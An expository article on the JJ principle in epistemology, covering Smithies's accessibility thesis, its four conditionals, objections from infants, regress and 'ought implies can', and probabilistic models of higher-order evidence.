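# The JJ Principle: Does Justification to Believe Require Justification to Believe One Is Justified?

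## Justification, evidence and evidential probability

The JJ principle is a thesis in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. According to the principle, you have justification to believe something if and only if you have justification to believe that you have that justification. The two Js stand for justification to believe a claim about the world and justification to believe a claim about your own justification.

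Suppose the weather service forecasts rain for tomorrow and dark clouds are building in the west. Your evidence is good enough to make it reasonable to believe that it will rain. The JJ principle implies that you also have good reason to think your evidence is good enough. Opponents think your evidence could be sufficient even if you lack adequate reason to think it is, or even have good reason to think it isn't.

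Much depends on what "having justification" means. Declan Smithies, whose *Moore's Paradox and the Accessibility of Justification* (2012) set out the recent case for the principle, takes it to mean that belief is the most reasonable attitude for you to adopt, all things considered. That is, you have reasons to believe the proposition, and no stronger reasons for another attitude outweigh or defeat them. Smithies does not think the notion can be defined in more basic terms.

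### Having justification and using it

You can have justification to believe something that you don't yet believe. Someone who has read the forecast and seen the clouds has justification to believe it will rain, even if they have been too busy to draw that conclusion. Epistemologists call this propositional justification. Doxastic justification applies to beliefs people actually hold, and it requires more than good evidence. A second person might have the same evidence but believe it will rain only because a coin landed heads. Their belief may be true, but it isn't doxastically justified because it isn't based on the evidence.

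On the usual account, which Silva and Oliveira lay out in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, a belief has doxastic justification when the believer has sufficient reasons for it and properly bases it on those reasons. They illustrate proper basing with a case from the philosopher John Turri, in which two jurors both know that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was at the scene and left fingerprints on the weapon. Miss Proper sees that these facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely and concludes that the defendant is guilty. Miss Improper draws the same conclusion from the same facts, but she accepts that they make guilt likely because of a tea-leaf reading. Only Miss Proper's belief is justified, although both jurors reason from good evidence.

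The JJ principle concerns propositional justification because no one can always tell what their beliefs are based on. Egeland (2020) makes this point in *The Problem with Trusting Unfamiliar Faculties*, using a thought experiment from Jonathan Schaffer in which a demon makes people believe things through guesswork or wishful thinking while leaving them with the impression that they reasoned properly. The victims may have good evidence, but they cannot detect that they are not using it. A principle that promised access to doxastic justification would therefore fail for reasons unrelated to what the evidence supports.

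Smithies distinguishes three attitudes that a person may have reason to adopt toward a proposition. To believe a proposition is, roughly, to be disposed to judge it true; to disbelieve it is to be disposed to judge it false; and to withhold is to be disposed to judge that the question is open. Withholding is itself an attitude, so someone who has never thought about tomorrow's weather does not withhold on whether it will rain, but someone who has looked at the sky and found it inconclusive does. Smithies assumes that for any proposition you have justification for exactly one of the three attitudes.

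### What your evidence supports

Evidentialists hold that your evidence determines whether you are justified in believing a proposition, disbelieving it or withholding judgement. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) gave the classic statement of the view, that an attitude toward a proposition is justified for you at a time if and only if it fits the evidence you have at that time. Someone with normal eyesight who looks at a green lawn in daylight has evidence that fits believing there is something green ahead. Nobody's evidence favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd number, so the fitting attitude is to withhold judgement. Anyone who has tasted sugar has evidence that fits disbelieving that it is sour.

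The relevant evidence is all and only the evidence you have. Feldman and Conee describe a young physicist who is too absorbed in admiring his own lecture to notice a colleague's devastating objection. He may deserve criticism as an inquirer, but they hold that if his evidence is the same as it was before the lecture, believing his theory is as well justified as it was then. Evidentialists must explain when a person possesses a piece of evidence and what it is for evidence to support a proposition. In *Prospects for Evidentialism*, Beddor asks whether they can do this without implicitly relying on the notion of justification they set out to explain.

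One influential answer to the question about support is that support comes in degrees and that the degrees behave like probabilities. The probability of a proposition given a person's total evidence is its evidential probability, written Pr(p). If the evidence is *e*, the standard formula is

Pr(p given e) = Pr(p and e) / Pr(e).

Suppose the forecast is your only evidence, and there are a hundred equally plausible ways for today's forecast and tomorrow's weather to turn out. The service forecasts rain in 30 of them, and rain follows in 27 of those 30. The evidential probability of rain, given the forecast, is 0.27 / 0.30, or 0.9. Now you notice that the barometer is rising. Suppose it rises in 5 of the 30 cases with a forecast of rain, and rain follows in only 3 of those 5. The probability of rain on your enlarged evidence drops to 3/5, or 0.6. The forecast still favours rain, but your total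 evidence now favours it much less than the forecast alone did.

On the threshold view, you have justification to believe a proposition when its probability reaches some fixed level short of certainty. With a threshold of 0.85, you have justification to believe in the rain before you look at the barometer but not afterwards. You don't then have justification to disbelieve in it either, since the probability of a dry day is only 0.4, so you should withhold judgment. Byrne (2021), in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, observes that the threshold must be above 0.5, because nobody has justification to believe both a proposition and its negation, and that Smithies's talk of support to "a high enough degree" implies that it can be below 1. Littlejohn (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge and Normality*, discusses the view's well-known difficulty with lotteries. It can be extremely probable that your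 ticket has lost, yet many philosophers deny that you are justified in flatly believing this before the result is announced.

Probability makes the question about the rain more precise. The proposition that your evidence makes rain 0.9 probable has its own evidential probability. That probability might be 1, or it might be lower if your evidence leaves open how strongly it supports rain. In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies maintains that it is always 1.

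### Evidential probability is not confidence

A person's actual degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence, can differ from the evidential probability. If the evidence makes rain tomorrow 0.9 probable, one person with that evidence may be 99 percent confident of rain and another 40 percent, but the evidential probability is 0.9 for both. Nobody in this debate identifies evidential probabilities with the credences of actual people.

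Timothy Williamson argues that evidential probabilities are not the credences a perfectly rational being would have on the same evidence. Eder reconstructs his argument in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*. Suppose *a* is a logical truth so complicated that, on our evidence, very probably nobody has great confidence in it. Let *b* be the hypothesis that nobody has great confidence in *a*. Since *a* is a logical truth, "*a* and *b*" is equivalent to *b*, and a perfectly rational being gives equivalent propositions equal credence. If that being had our evidence, it would have to be highly confident of "*a*, and nobody has great confidence in *a*", which would be self-defeating. So no perfectly rational being could have our evidence, because it would be confident of *a* and aware of that confidence, and this awareness would be evidence we lack.

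Williamson concludes that evidential probability rests on something like how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, regardless of what credences anyone has or would have. Eder thinks this goes too far, because even if the argument works against appeals to imaginary ideal agents, evidential probabilities could still be the credences that a person with that evidence ought to have. Byrne reports that Smithies takes evidential probability to be a distinct kind of probability that can't be defined in terms of objective chance or anyone's confidence.

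On any of these readings, the notion is highly idealized. If your evidence entails a conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as the evidence, no matter how long the proof is or how little chance you have of finding it. Feldman and Conee are willing to accept standards of this sort. They compare them to the standard for an A in a demanding course, which is not faulty just because most students cannot meet it.

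### Internalism and externalism

The JJ principle is part of a wider dispute between internalists and externalists about justification. Both terms are used for positions on two different questions.

Internalists think that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker, which on one common reading means the thinker's mental life. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, formulate this as the claim that any two possible people who are exactly alike mentally are exactly alike in what they are justified in believing. They argue from pairs of cases. In one, Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and each believes that it is very warm today because yesterday's newspaper forecast it. Then Bob steps outside and feels the heat. His belief is now better justified than Ray's, and something in his mind has changed. Feldman and Conee admit that a handful of such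 cases cannot prove that there are no exceptions. Externalists think there are exceptions, because things outside the mind can also affect justification, such as whether the process that produced a belief is reliable.

The other question is what access a thinker has, by introspection and reflection, to their own justification. Here too there is a weaker and a stronger demand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains. Some philosophers require only that you have access to your grounds or evidence, while others require access to whether those grounds give you adequate justification. The JJ principle is a version of the stronger demand. Egeland illustrates the difference with Johnny, who remembers a trustworthy geography teacher telling him that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland. Johnny has access to the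 memory but not to the fact that it supports anything about Reykjavik, so from his perspective it has no bearing on the question. He therefore meets only the weaker demand.

An internalist about the first question need not accept any of this. There may be parts of our mental lives that we cannot reach by reflection, and Feldman and Conee themselves prefer to define internalism without mentioning access. Conversely, Rosenkranz's *The Structure of Justification* develops an account of propositional justification that is neutral between internalism and externalism, and derives from it principles that most philosophers had thought required an internalist conception. So it would be a mistake to equate the JJ principle with internalism.

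### Being justified, and being justified in thinking so

Others before Smithies required the stronger kind of access. Roderick Chisholm, whose *Theory of Knowledge* was a standard text from the 1960s on, held that if a proposition is evident to you and you consider it, then it is also evident to you that it is evident. In 1985, Laurence BonJour set a more demanding requirement. He held that your belief that it will rain is justified only if you also justifiably believe that the belief has a certain feature (it comes from the weather service, say) and that beliefs with this feature are highly likely to be true.

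BonJour's condition faces two problems because it concerns the beliefs people actually hold. If every justified belief requires further justified beliefs about its credentials, those require more in turn, and no human mind can hold them all. Small children would also have no justified beliefs, since they lack the concept of a belief's being likely to be true. Smithies accepts both criticisms and restates the condition in terms of propositional justification. The restated condition still requires you to have justification to believe an endless series of things, but you need not believe any of them.

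In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, William Alston argued that many of the best epistemologists had confused being justified in believing *p* with being justified in believing that one is justified in believing *p*. A typical target is Keith Lehrer, who had written that a person to whom something looks red cannot justifiably conclude that it is red without information that the conditions are normal. Alston agrees that the conditions must be normal, but sees no reason why the person must also know that they are. You would need that information to defend the higher-level claim that your belief about the colour is justified, and Alston suspects that Lehrer's requirement seems plausible only because it has been confused with a requirement for defending that claim. He gives the example of his dog, which knows that a walk is coming because it sees him fetch the chain, but has no views about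 whether chains are good evidence of walks.

A related mistake is to confuse being justified with showing that one is. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, Alston (1985) gives the example of seeing milk on the table. You are justified in believing that it is there even if you have done nothing to show that you are. Alston also distinguishes having adequate evidence from being justified in believing that one has it. He allows that a person could be justified in believing that they have adequate evidence when they do not, and such a person would be free of blame.

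Alston's distinction shows that the JJ principle needs an argument. Justification and justification for thinking one has it sound alike, but that doesn't show that the first must come with the second. The principle could still be true, since two distinct conditions can always occur together, as having three sides and having three angles do in closed plane figures. Alston himself notes that Chisholm proposed a bridging principle and argued for it.

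The dog example is harder to dismiss. A defender can reply that the dog has propositional justification for claims about its evidence that it could never formulate. Smithies holds this view because he thinks a creature's evidence can support claims that the creature is unable to believe. Byrne questions a related claim of Smithies's, that thinkers are always in a position to know facts about their own experience. Byrne says that you are normally in a position to know something if you could know it by looking or by thinking it through, and that a creature that would first need drastically better concepts is not in that position. If having justification is supposed to put a thinker within reach of knowledge, the reply about the dog relies on a very loose sense of "within reach".

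### The KK principle

The JJ principle has a better-known relative about knowledge, the KK principle. In its simplest form, KK is the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it. A more cautious version, also described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, is that if you know something, you are *in a position* to know that you know it. Jaakko Hintikka defended KK in 1962, but only for a very demanding concept of knowledge, on which you know something only if your evidence is so strong that no further inquiry could give you reason to stop believing it. He reasoned that such evidence would have to rule out the possibility that you do not know, because discovering through later inquiry that you did not know would give you a reason to stop believing.

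The principle is much harder to defend for everyday knowledge. If knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, you can know that it will rain without having any idea that your source is reliable, and then you may have no way of knowing that you know. Williamson uses cases of gradual change to argue more generally that we can know something without being in a position to know that we know it.

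JJ could still hold even if KK fails. Knowledge has to be true, and on Williamson's view it also has to be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Justification on the threshold view requires neither. Your evidence might make it 0.95 probable that you know it will rain, which gives you justification to believe that you know, even though that belief would be too risky to count as knowledge. This would be a counterexample to KK but not to JJ. Howell, in a review of Smithies's 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, reports a further reply to arguments of Williamson's type, which is that they apply to doxastic justification, because imperfect thinkers like us cannot always form the right beliefs about our own condition, but not to propositional justification. An opponent of JJ therefore has to show that the evidence itself can be misleading about what it supports,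 or give no indication of it, and not just that people misjudge the evidence.

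## The JJ principle and its four parts

The JJ principle is one half of a larger claim, which Smithies calls the accessibility thesis. The larger claim covers what you have justification to believe and also what you lack justification to believe. With J for "you have justification to believe that" and ¬ for "it is not the case that", the two halves are:

- Positive: Jp ↔ JJp
- Negative: ¬Jp ↔ J¬Jp

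The positive half is the JJ principle itself. According to the negative half, you lack justification to believe that it will rain if and only if you have justification to believe that you lack that justification. You can lack it because your evidence suggests that it will stay dry or because your evidence leaves the question open.

### Four conditionals

Each double arrow joins two conditionals. The upward one, which Smithies calls self-intimation, runs from a fact about what you have justification to believe to justification for believing that fact. The downward one runs from justification for believing such a fact to the fact itself. He calls it infallibility because it means you never have this kind of justification for believing a falsehood. Ordinary justification is fallible, since you can have excellent reason to expect rain when it isn't going to rain.

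| Thesis | In words | What a counterexample would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Positive self-intimation: Jp → JJp | If you have justification to believe it will rain, you have justification to believe that you have it. | Your evidence for rain is good enough, but you lack justification to believe that it is. |
| Negative self-intimation: ¬Jp → J¬Jp | If you lack justification to believe it will rain, you have justification to believe that you lack it. | Your evidence for rain is too weak, but you lack justification to believe that it is too weak. |
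| Positive infallibility: JJp → Jp | If you have justification to believe that you have justification to believe it will rain, then you do have it. | You have justification to believe that your evidence for rain is good enough, and it isn't. |
| Negative infallibility: J¬Jp → ¬Jp | If you have justification to believe that you lack justification to believe it will rain, then you do lack it. | You have justification to believe that your evidence for rain is too weak, and in fact it is good enough. |

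Self-intimation is easier to attack than infallibility, because a counterexample requires only that your evidence not indicate whether you are justified. A counterexample to infallibility requires evidence that misleads you about your own justification.

### How the four hang together

Tal (2018), in *Self-Intimation, Infallibility, and Higher-Order Evidence*, derives the two infallibility theses from the two self-intimation theses by assuming that you never have justification to believe a proposition while also having justification to believe its negation. Rosenkranz makes the same assumption and explains why it is modest. You can have some reason to expect rain and some reason to expect a dry day. But justification here means justification all things considered, so if those reasons balance, you have justification for neither belief. On the threshold view, the assumption holds whenever the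 threshold is above 0.5, because the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

Negative infallibility follows from positive self-intimation like this:

1. Suppose you have justification to believe that you lack justification to believe p (J¬Jp).
2. Then you do not also have justification to believe that you have it (¬JJp), since nobody has justification for a proposition and its negation.
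3. By positive self-intimation, if you had justification to believe p, you would have justification to believe that you had it (Jp → JJp).
4. So you lack justification to believe p (¬Jp).

The derivation of positive infallibility from negative self-intimation has the same shape:

1. Suppose you have justification to believe that you have justification to believe p (JJp).
2. Then you do not have justification to believe that you lack it (¬J¬Jp).
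3. By negative self-intimation, if you lacked justification to believe p, you would have justification to believe that you lacked it (¬Jp → J¬Jp).
4. So you have justification to believe p (Jp).

The positive self-intimation thesis yields the negative infallibility thesis, and the negative self-intimation thesis yields the positive infallibility thesis. So a case in which your evidence for p is good enough, but you have justification to believe that it isn't, would refute both negative infallibility and positive self-intimation.

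Tal finds no equally simple route from infallibility back to self-intimation. The obstacle is a case in which your evidence leaves it completely open whether you have justification to expect rain, so that the reasonable attitude to that question is to withhold judgment. Both infallibility theses are true in this case, but only because you have no higher-level justification that could be in error. But you either have justification to expect rain or you don't, and either way one of the self-intimation theses is false.

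Smithies calls this situation justified agnosticism, and he shows that infallibility entails self-intimation if we rule it out. Ruling it out means that if you lack justification to believe that you have justification for p, then you have justification to believe that you lack it (¬JJp → J¬Jp). If you have justification for p, negative infallibility excludes J¬Jp, so JJp must hold. If you lack justification for p, positive infallibility excludes JJp, so J¬Jp must hold. Philosophers who accept infallibility but reject self-intimation must therefore allow that justified agnosticism is possible. Alvin Goldman, who accepted negative infallibility in 1986 while rejecting self-intimation, runs into difficulty on this point.

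Tal also considers why the levels of justification would always match, if they do. Justification might "bubble up", so that what you have justification to believe about the rain settles what you have justification to believe about your justification, or it might "trickle down" from the higher level to the lower. Bubbling up gives you both self-intimation and infallibility, whereas trickling down gives you only infallibility. Tal takes this to favour bubbling up. But this argument appeals to economy, and a philosopher with independent grounds for ruling out justified agnosticism could derive all four conditionals from a trickle-down view.

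### Exactly one reasonable attitude

The JJ principle and Tal's assumption together entail three of the four conditionals. Jp → JJp and JJp → Jp hold by the definition of the principle, and the first of these, with Tal's assumption, entails J¬Jp → ¬Jp. The fourth conditional, negative self-intimation (¬Jp → J¬Jp), doesn't follow, and Smithies relies on two assumptions about belief, disbelief and withholding to derive it.

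Justification is *exhaustive* if, for any proposition, you have justification for at least one of the three attitudes. It is *exclusive* if you never have justification for more than one. Together these give *uniqueness*, which means that for any proposition you have justification for exactly one attitude. The threshold view has this structure. With a threshold of 0.85, you have justification to believe whatever is at least 0.85 probable, to disbelieve whatever is at most 0.15 probable, and to withhold on everything in between.

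One might doubt exhaustiveness because many questions are too trivial to deserve any attitude, as Gilbert Harman's advice against cluttering the mind suggests. Smithies answers that triviality is a practical reason for not taking up a question, and that your evidence still makes one of the attitudes most reasonable. The three attitudes are also so broad that it is hard to see what fourth option the evidence could favour. Withholding, for instance, is compatible with a confidence of exactly 0.5 or with a vague spread of confidence.

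Exclusiveness is more contentious. Some philosophers think the same evidence can make it reasonable to believe a theory and equally reasonable to stay undecided. Raleigh, in *Comments on Smithies*, rejects uniqueness and thinks there may be genuine rational dilemmas, which Smithies denies.

The derivation of the negative thesis appears in an early draft of *Why Justification Matters*, a chapter that Smithies published in 2015. It begins by extending the JJ principle from belief to all three attitudes: whichever attitude to p you have justification to take, you have justification to believe that this is so, and the converse holds too. For disbelief this adds nothing, because disbelieving p amounts to believing not-p. For withholding it is a new claim. The argument then goes:

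1. Suppose you lack justification to believe p.
2. By uniqueness (the exhaustive part), you have justification to disbelieve p or justification to withhold on it. Say it is withholding.
3. By the extended principle, you have justification to believe that you have justification to withhold.
4. By uniqueness (the exclusive part), if you have justification to withhold, you lack justification to believe p. Smithies holds that uniqueness, if true, is true *a priori*, so that everyone has justification to believe this conditional.
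5. By closure, justification to believe a conditional and justification to believe its "if" clause together give you justification to believe its "then" clause. So you have justification to believe that you lack justification to believe p.

The same steps work if the attitude in step 2 is disbelief.

The draft states closure as a biconditional, J(p → q) ↔ (Jp → Jq). This is too strong if the arrow has its usual logical meaning, on which a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. You have no justification to believe that the number of ducks in the world is even, so it is trivially true that if you have justification to believe that, you have justification to believe that sugar is sour. Read from right to left, the biconditional then implies that you have justification to believe that if the number of ducks is even, sugar is sour. Since you know that sugar isn't sour, you could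 conclude that the number of ducks is odd. This problem doesn't affect step 5, which uses closure only from left to right.

Even that direction can fail on the threshold view, because small uncertainties add up. A claim and a conditional that are each 0.9 probable can lead to a conclusion that is only 0.8 probable. The problem doesn't arise if the conditional is certain, as an *a priori* truth plausibly is. Step 4 is therefore the vulnerable step. Anyone who thinks that evidence sometimes permits either belief or withholding will reject it, but can still accept Tal's derivation, which excludes only justification for both a proposition and its negation. Smithies's stronger claim, that your evidence always makes it certain how probable it makes any proposition, would yield the negative thesis directly.

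### Infants, animals and the regress

The two oldest objections to principles of this kind are that they demand too much sophistication and that they start an infinite regress. Both count against BonJour, who held that every justified belief must rest on what he called a meta-justificatory argument. The believer must accept this argument, which concludes from some feature of the belief that the belief is highly likely to be true.

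A toddler who sees the family cat on the sofa and believes it is there has no argument of the kind BonJour requires, so on his condition the belief is unjustified. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) is the founding statement of reliabilism, the view that justified beliefs are those that come from reliable processes. Goldman considered adding a similar requirement to his theory but rejected it because it would deprive animals and young children of justified beliefs.

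Because of the regress, adults fare no better in the end: no finite creature would have any justified beliefs.

Smithies defends the propositional version of the accessibility thesis, which has neither consequence. The toddler must have justification to believe that it has justification for its belief about the cat, but it doesn't have to form that further belief or possess the concept of justification. The series Jp, JJp, JJJp and so on is still infinite, but it resembles a series that starts with any truth. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, true that this is true, and so on, and each of these claims can be true even though the series never ends.

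In the published version of the chapter, Smithies (2015) holds that the belief of a creature that cannot reflect, such as a toddler, is justified if an idealized counterpart who had the same evidence and could reflect on it would still hold the belief on the same basis.

Another of Goldman's cases doesn't depend on a lack of concepts. You learned something from compelling evidence but have since forgotten the evidence. Goldman thinks your belief is still justified, although you may not know that it is and may be unable to defend it if asked. To use this against the propositional version, he would have to show that your *present* evidence supports the belief without supporting the claim that you have justification for it, and your inability to defend the belief doesn't show that. A defender of JJ could say that your seeming to remember the fact supports both, or that you have justification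 for neither now that you've forgotten the original evidence.

### Can evidence support what you are unable to believe?

The escape works only if you can have justification to believe something you are unable to believe, and many epistemologists deny that you can. If they are right, the old objections apply again and the regress becomes a sceptical argument. No human can believe a proposition with a thousand nested clauses about justification. If nobody can have justification to believe what they cannot believe, nobody has justification to believe that proposition. By JJ, nobody then has justification to believe the proposition one level down, and so on down to the claim that it will rain.

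Goldman builds a limit of this kind into his definition. He distinguishes *ex post* justification, which belongs to a belief someone actually holds, from *ex ante* justification, which you can have before you form the belief. You are *ex ante* justified in believing p if and only if you have available a reliable belief-forming operation that, applied to your total cognitive state, would more or less immediately give you an *ex post* justified belief in p. Alston's dog presumably has an operation that leads it to expect a walk when it sees the chain, but it has none that leads it to beliefs about its own justification. So on Goldman's definition positive self-intimation is false.

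Smithies thinks this definition gets the order of explanation backwards. You can form a justified belief *because* you have justification for it and the psychological abilities to use that justification. A definition shouldn't settle whether those abilities are always present. The point is fair, but it applies equally to a definition that assumes the opposite answer. *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology* describes the common ground as a distinction between being in a good enough position to believe and believing well enough, and treats what puts someone in a good enough position as a substantive question.

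One argument for a limit appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. If you have justification to believe something, you ought to believe it on the basis of that justification.
2. If you ought to believe it on that basis, you can.
3. So if you have justification to believe something, you can believe it on the basis of that justification.

The conclusion faces fairly clear counterexamples. Drugs, brainwashing or mental illness can prevent people from believing what their evidence plainly supports. Their condition excuses them from blame, but it doesn't change the evidence. Feldman and Conee make a similar distinction with a paranoid man whose uncontrollable craving for attention makes him believe he is being spied on. He deserves no blame for the belief, but it is still unjustified.

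Richard Feldman rejects the second premise. He argues that some "oughts" come with a role, however badly the person in the role performs: a chef ought to cook well, and a juggler ought not to drop anything. Believing is a role we all have, and we ought to do it right even when we can't. Jon Altschul criticizes this account of role-oughts and tries to keep a place for epistemic duty while granting that "ought" implies "can". In his view, we are responsible for the bodily and mental activities that influence our beliefs, but not for the beliefs themselves. That would undercut the first premise, since our duties would concern how we inquire rather than what we believe. Alston's work suggests another way to reject the first premise, by treating justification as an ideal rather than a source of obligations. David Christensen, who defends demanding ideals of rationality, says that in epistemology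 "we need not grade on effort". A chess player can fall short of perfect play without being at fault, but perfect play is still the standard.

These replies defeat the argument from "ought" implies "can", but they don't establish everything that JJ needs. The drugged or deluded person has lost an ability that people normally have, whereas a toddler has not yet acquired the relevant ability, and no one will ever be able to grasp the thousandth step in the series. You could accept that illness doesn't cancel justification and still hold that the normal abilities of a species, whether humans or dogs, limit what its members can have justification to believe.

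Feldman and Conee's support here is uncertain. Smithies quotes them as saying that the attitude that best fits the evidence would still be the justified one even if it were beyond human powers. But in the same discussion they say there is no reason to think that infinitely many beliefs ever fit anyone's evidence. Ordinary evidence has infinitely many consequences, they argue, but it never makes it evident of each one that it is a consequence. They add that even if more beliefs fit your evidence than you could hold at once, none of them need be impossible to hold on its own. The JJ series is different, because its later members are each too complicated for anyone to believe. So JJ requires a more idealized notion of support than the one Feldman and Conee had in mind.

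Raleigh challenges the idealization with an example from Smithies's 2019 book. Two people have exactly similar experiences, one of an apple called Fido and the other of an indistinguishable apple called Fifi. Smithies holds that each has justification for beliefs about both apples, although each can think only about the apple in view. Raleigh then supposes that each person sees both apples, with the positions reversed for the second person. Their experiences still match, so by the same reasoning each has justification to believe that Fido is on the left and Fifi on the right, and also to believe the opposite. Nothing now prevents either person from forming either belief, yet anyone who formed both would have at least one unjustified belief. The result also fits badly with the assumption that nobody has justification for both a proposition and its negation. However, it depends on the view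 that exactly similar experiences justify exactly the same beliefs, which is not part of JJ.

Raleigh's other, more general worry concerns the failings that Smithies says stop people from using their justification: they may lack concepts, or be inattentive, undiscriminating or delusional. An ideally rational agent would have none of these failings. Delusion is obviously a failure of rationality, but the others are less obviously so. For example, a person's visual field might be full of coloured dots that move and change too fast for the person to follow any one of them. Raleigh compares this limit on attention to short-sightedness, which nobody considers irrational. If this comparison is right, Smithies needs to explain why an ideally rational agent would have no limits on attention or concepts but could still be short-sighted.

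Smithies recognizes that his notion of justification differs from the one we use in everyday assessments of belief. Gottlob Frege based his reconstruction of arithmetic on a principle, Axiom V, from which Bertrand Russell later derived a contradiction. Frege's belief in the axiom was justified by ordinary standards until then, but it was never justified by Smithies's standard, because it would not have survived ideal reflection. Smithies connects the two standards by saying that a belief is justified in the ordinary sense when it comes close enough to the ideal, and that the context determines how close is enough. But this doesn't mean the JJ principle holds for ordinary justification, because someone's belief about the rain might come close enough to the ideal even though every belief they could form about their own justification fell well short of it.

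## The accessibility constraint on higher-order probabilities

All four conditionals follow from one claim about evidential probability, the accessibility constraint. Under this constraint, if your evidence makes rain 0.9 probable, then your evidence also makes it certain that rain is exactly 0.9 probable. The constraint goes well beyond the JJ principle, which concerns only whether your evidence for rain is good enough.

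### Probabilities of probabilities

A claim about what your evidence makes probable can have a probability of its own, because the claim could have been false if your evidence had been different.

Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives a small model of this. Someone gives you an argument that a universal basic income is affordable, and the argument is either good or bad. Dorst supposes that good arguments are easier to recognize than bad ones, because the bad arguments people repeat in public tend to be the ones that seem good. If the argument is good, your evidence makes it 0.8 probable that it is good. If it is bad, your evidence makes it only 0.6 probable that it is bad, and so 0.4 probable that it is good.

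In this model, your evidence makes it 0.8 probable that the argument is good if and only if the argument is good. The claim that this probability is 0.8 is therefore true in exactly the same possibility as the claim that the argument is good, so the two must be equally probable. This means that if the argument is good, it is 0.8 probable that it is 0.8 probable that the argument is good. Further levels work the same way. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, compares this to applying a mathematical function twice. Once you have defined f, you don't need another definition for f(f(x)). Similarly, once you have said how probable everything is in each possible situation, the higher-order probabilities follow.

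The axioms of probability don't determine these values. They require that no probability is negative, that necessary truths have probability 1, and that the probabilities of two incompatible propositions add up to the probability that one or the other is true. Dorst's numbers satisfy these requirements whether the argument is good or bad. The axioms apply separately to the probabilities you have in each situation, so they don't constrain how the probabilities in one situation relate to those in another.

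The axiom about necessary truths does not settle the matter. If a particular assignment of probabilities gives rain 0.9, it is a necessary truth that this assignment does so, but you can still be unsure whether it is the assignment that fits your evidence. As Dorst explains, the symbol for rational probability works as a description, "the rational probabilities, whatever they are", and not as a name for one fixed set of numbers.

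### From the constraint to the JJ principle

The accessibility constraint fills the gap that the axioms leave:

Necessarily, if Pr(p) = n, then Pr(Pr(p) = n) = 1.

Smithies calls this constraint probabilistic accessibilism. Cheng, in *Three Hidden Aspects of Smithies' ERC*, quotes a nearly identical statement from Smithies' 2019 book, where it is the definition of accessibilism. Dorst's model violates the constraint because its second-order probability is 0.8, not 1. If the constraint is true and every proposition has a precise probability on your evidence, then any claim of the form "Pr(p) = n" has probability 1 if true and 0 if false.

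Evidential probability is not confidence, so people can be unsure what their evidence supports even if the constraint is true. The constraint implies only that their evidence doesn't support this uncertainty.

To derive the JJ principle, let t be the threshold for justified belief:

1. Suppose you have justification to believe p. Then Pr(p) = n, for some n that is at least t.
2. By the constraint, it is certain that Pr(p) = n.
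3. If Pr(p) = n, then Pr(p) is at least t. A proposition is at least as probable as anything that entails it, so it is certain that Pr(p) is at least t.
4. On the threshold view, this means it is certain that you have justification to believe p. So you have justification to believe that you have it (JJp).

The negative thesis has a parallel derivation:

1. Suppose you lack justification to believe p. Then Pr(p) = n, for some n below t.
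2. By the constraint, it is certain that Pr(p) = n, and so it is certain that Pr(p) is below t.
3. So you have justification to believe that you lack justification to believe p (J¬Jp).

The two infallibility theses, including the other direction of the JJ principle (JJp → Jp), then follow by Tal's derivation. This way of deriving the negative thesis doesn't need the contested assumption that evidence always favours exactly one of belief, disbelief and withholding.

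The argument from this constraint to the JJ principle also needs the threshold for justified belief to be certain. Suppose it is certain that the probability of rain is 0.86, but your evidence leaves open whether justified belief requires 0.85 or 0.9. Then it isn't certain that you have justification to believe it will rain. A defender can reply that the threshold is an *a priori* matter and so certain for everyone. This reply is harder to defend if the threshold rises with the practical stakes, because what is at stake is an empirical question.

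### JJ without the constraint

The derivation cannot be reversed. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and there are just two possible situations, a and b. In each, your evidence makes it 0.95 probable that you are in that situation.

| Proposition | Probability in a | Probability in b | Where you have justification to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are in a | 0.95 | 0.05 | In a only |
| You are in b | 0.05 | 0.95 | In b only |
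| You are in a or b | 1 | 1 | In both |
| You are in neither | 0 | 0 | In neither |

These are all the propositions in the model. You have justification to believe each one in exactly the situations where it is true. The claim that you have justification to believe p is therefore true in the same situations as p and has the same probability. So if you have justification for one, you have it for the other, and the JJ principle holds for every proposition. The negative thesis holds for the same reason.

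But the constraint fails. In a, the probability that you are in a is 0.95. In b, it is only 0.05, and your evidence in a doesn't rule out b. So in a, it is only 0.95 probable that the probability of a is 0.95.

Any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.95 gives the same table as 0.9. With a threshold above 0.95, you never have justification to believe that you are in a or that you are in b, and it is certain that you lack it. Both halves of the accessibility thesis still hold.

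In *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification* on the Brains Blog, Smithies defines accessibilism differently, as the view that you are always in a position to know which propositions you have justification to believe. This definition does not entail the constraint either. If we change 0.95 to 0.6 in the example and keep the threshold at 0.9, it is certain in both situations that you have justification to believe only the trivial proposition that you are in a or b. Your access to what you have justification to believe could hardly be better, but in a it is only 0.6 probable that a is 0.6 probable.

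An argument for the JJ principle therefore doesn't by itself support the constraint. According to Howell, Smithies defends JJ in the 2019 book by appeal to cases of clairvoyance, the irrationality of epistemic akrasia and the link between justification and reflection. If an argument of this kind shows only that whenever your evidence is good enough, you have justification to think it is, then it is compatible with everything in the table.

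Smithies goes further because he prefers to treat rationality as a single requirement, to believe what your evidence supports, with coherence built into the support relation. Some other philosophers think that respecting your evidence and keeping your beliefs coherent are separate requirements that can conflict. Probabilistic support already guarantees that evidence never strongly supports both rain and no rain. He says the constraint likewise guarantees that evidence never supports believing "it will rain, but my evidence probably doesn't support that".

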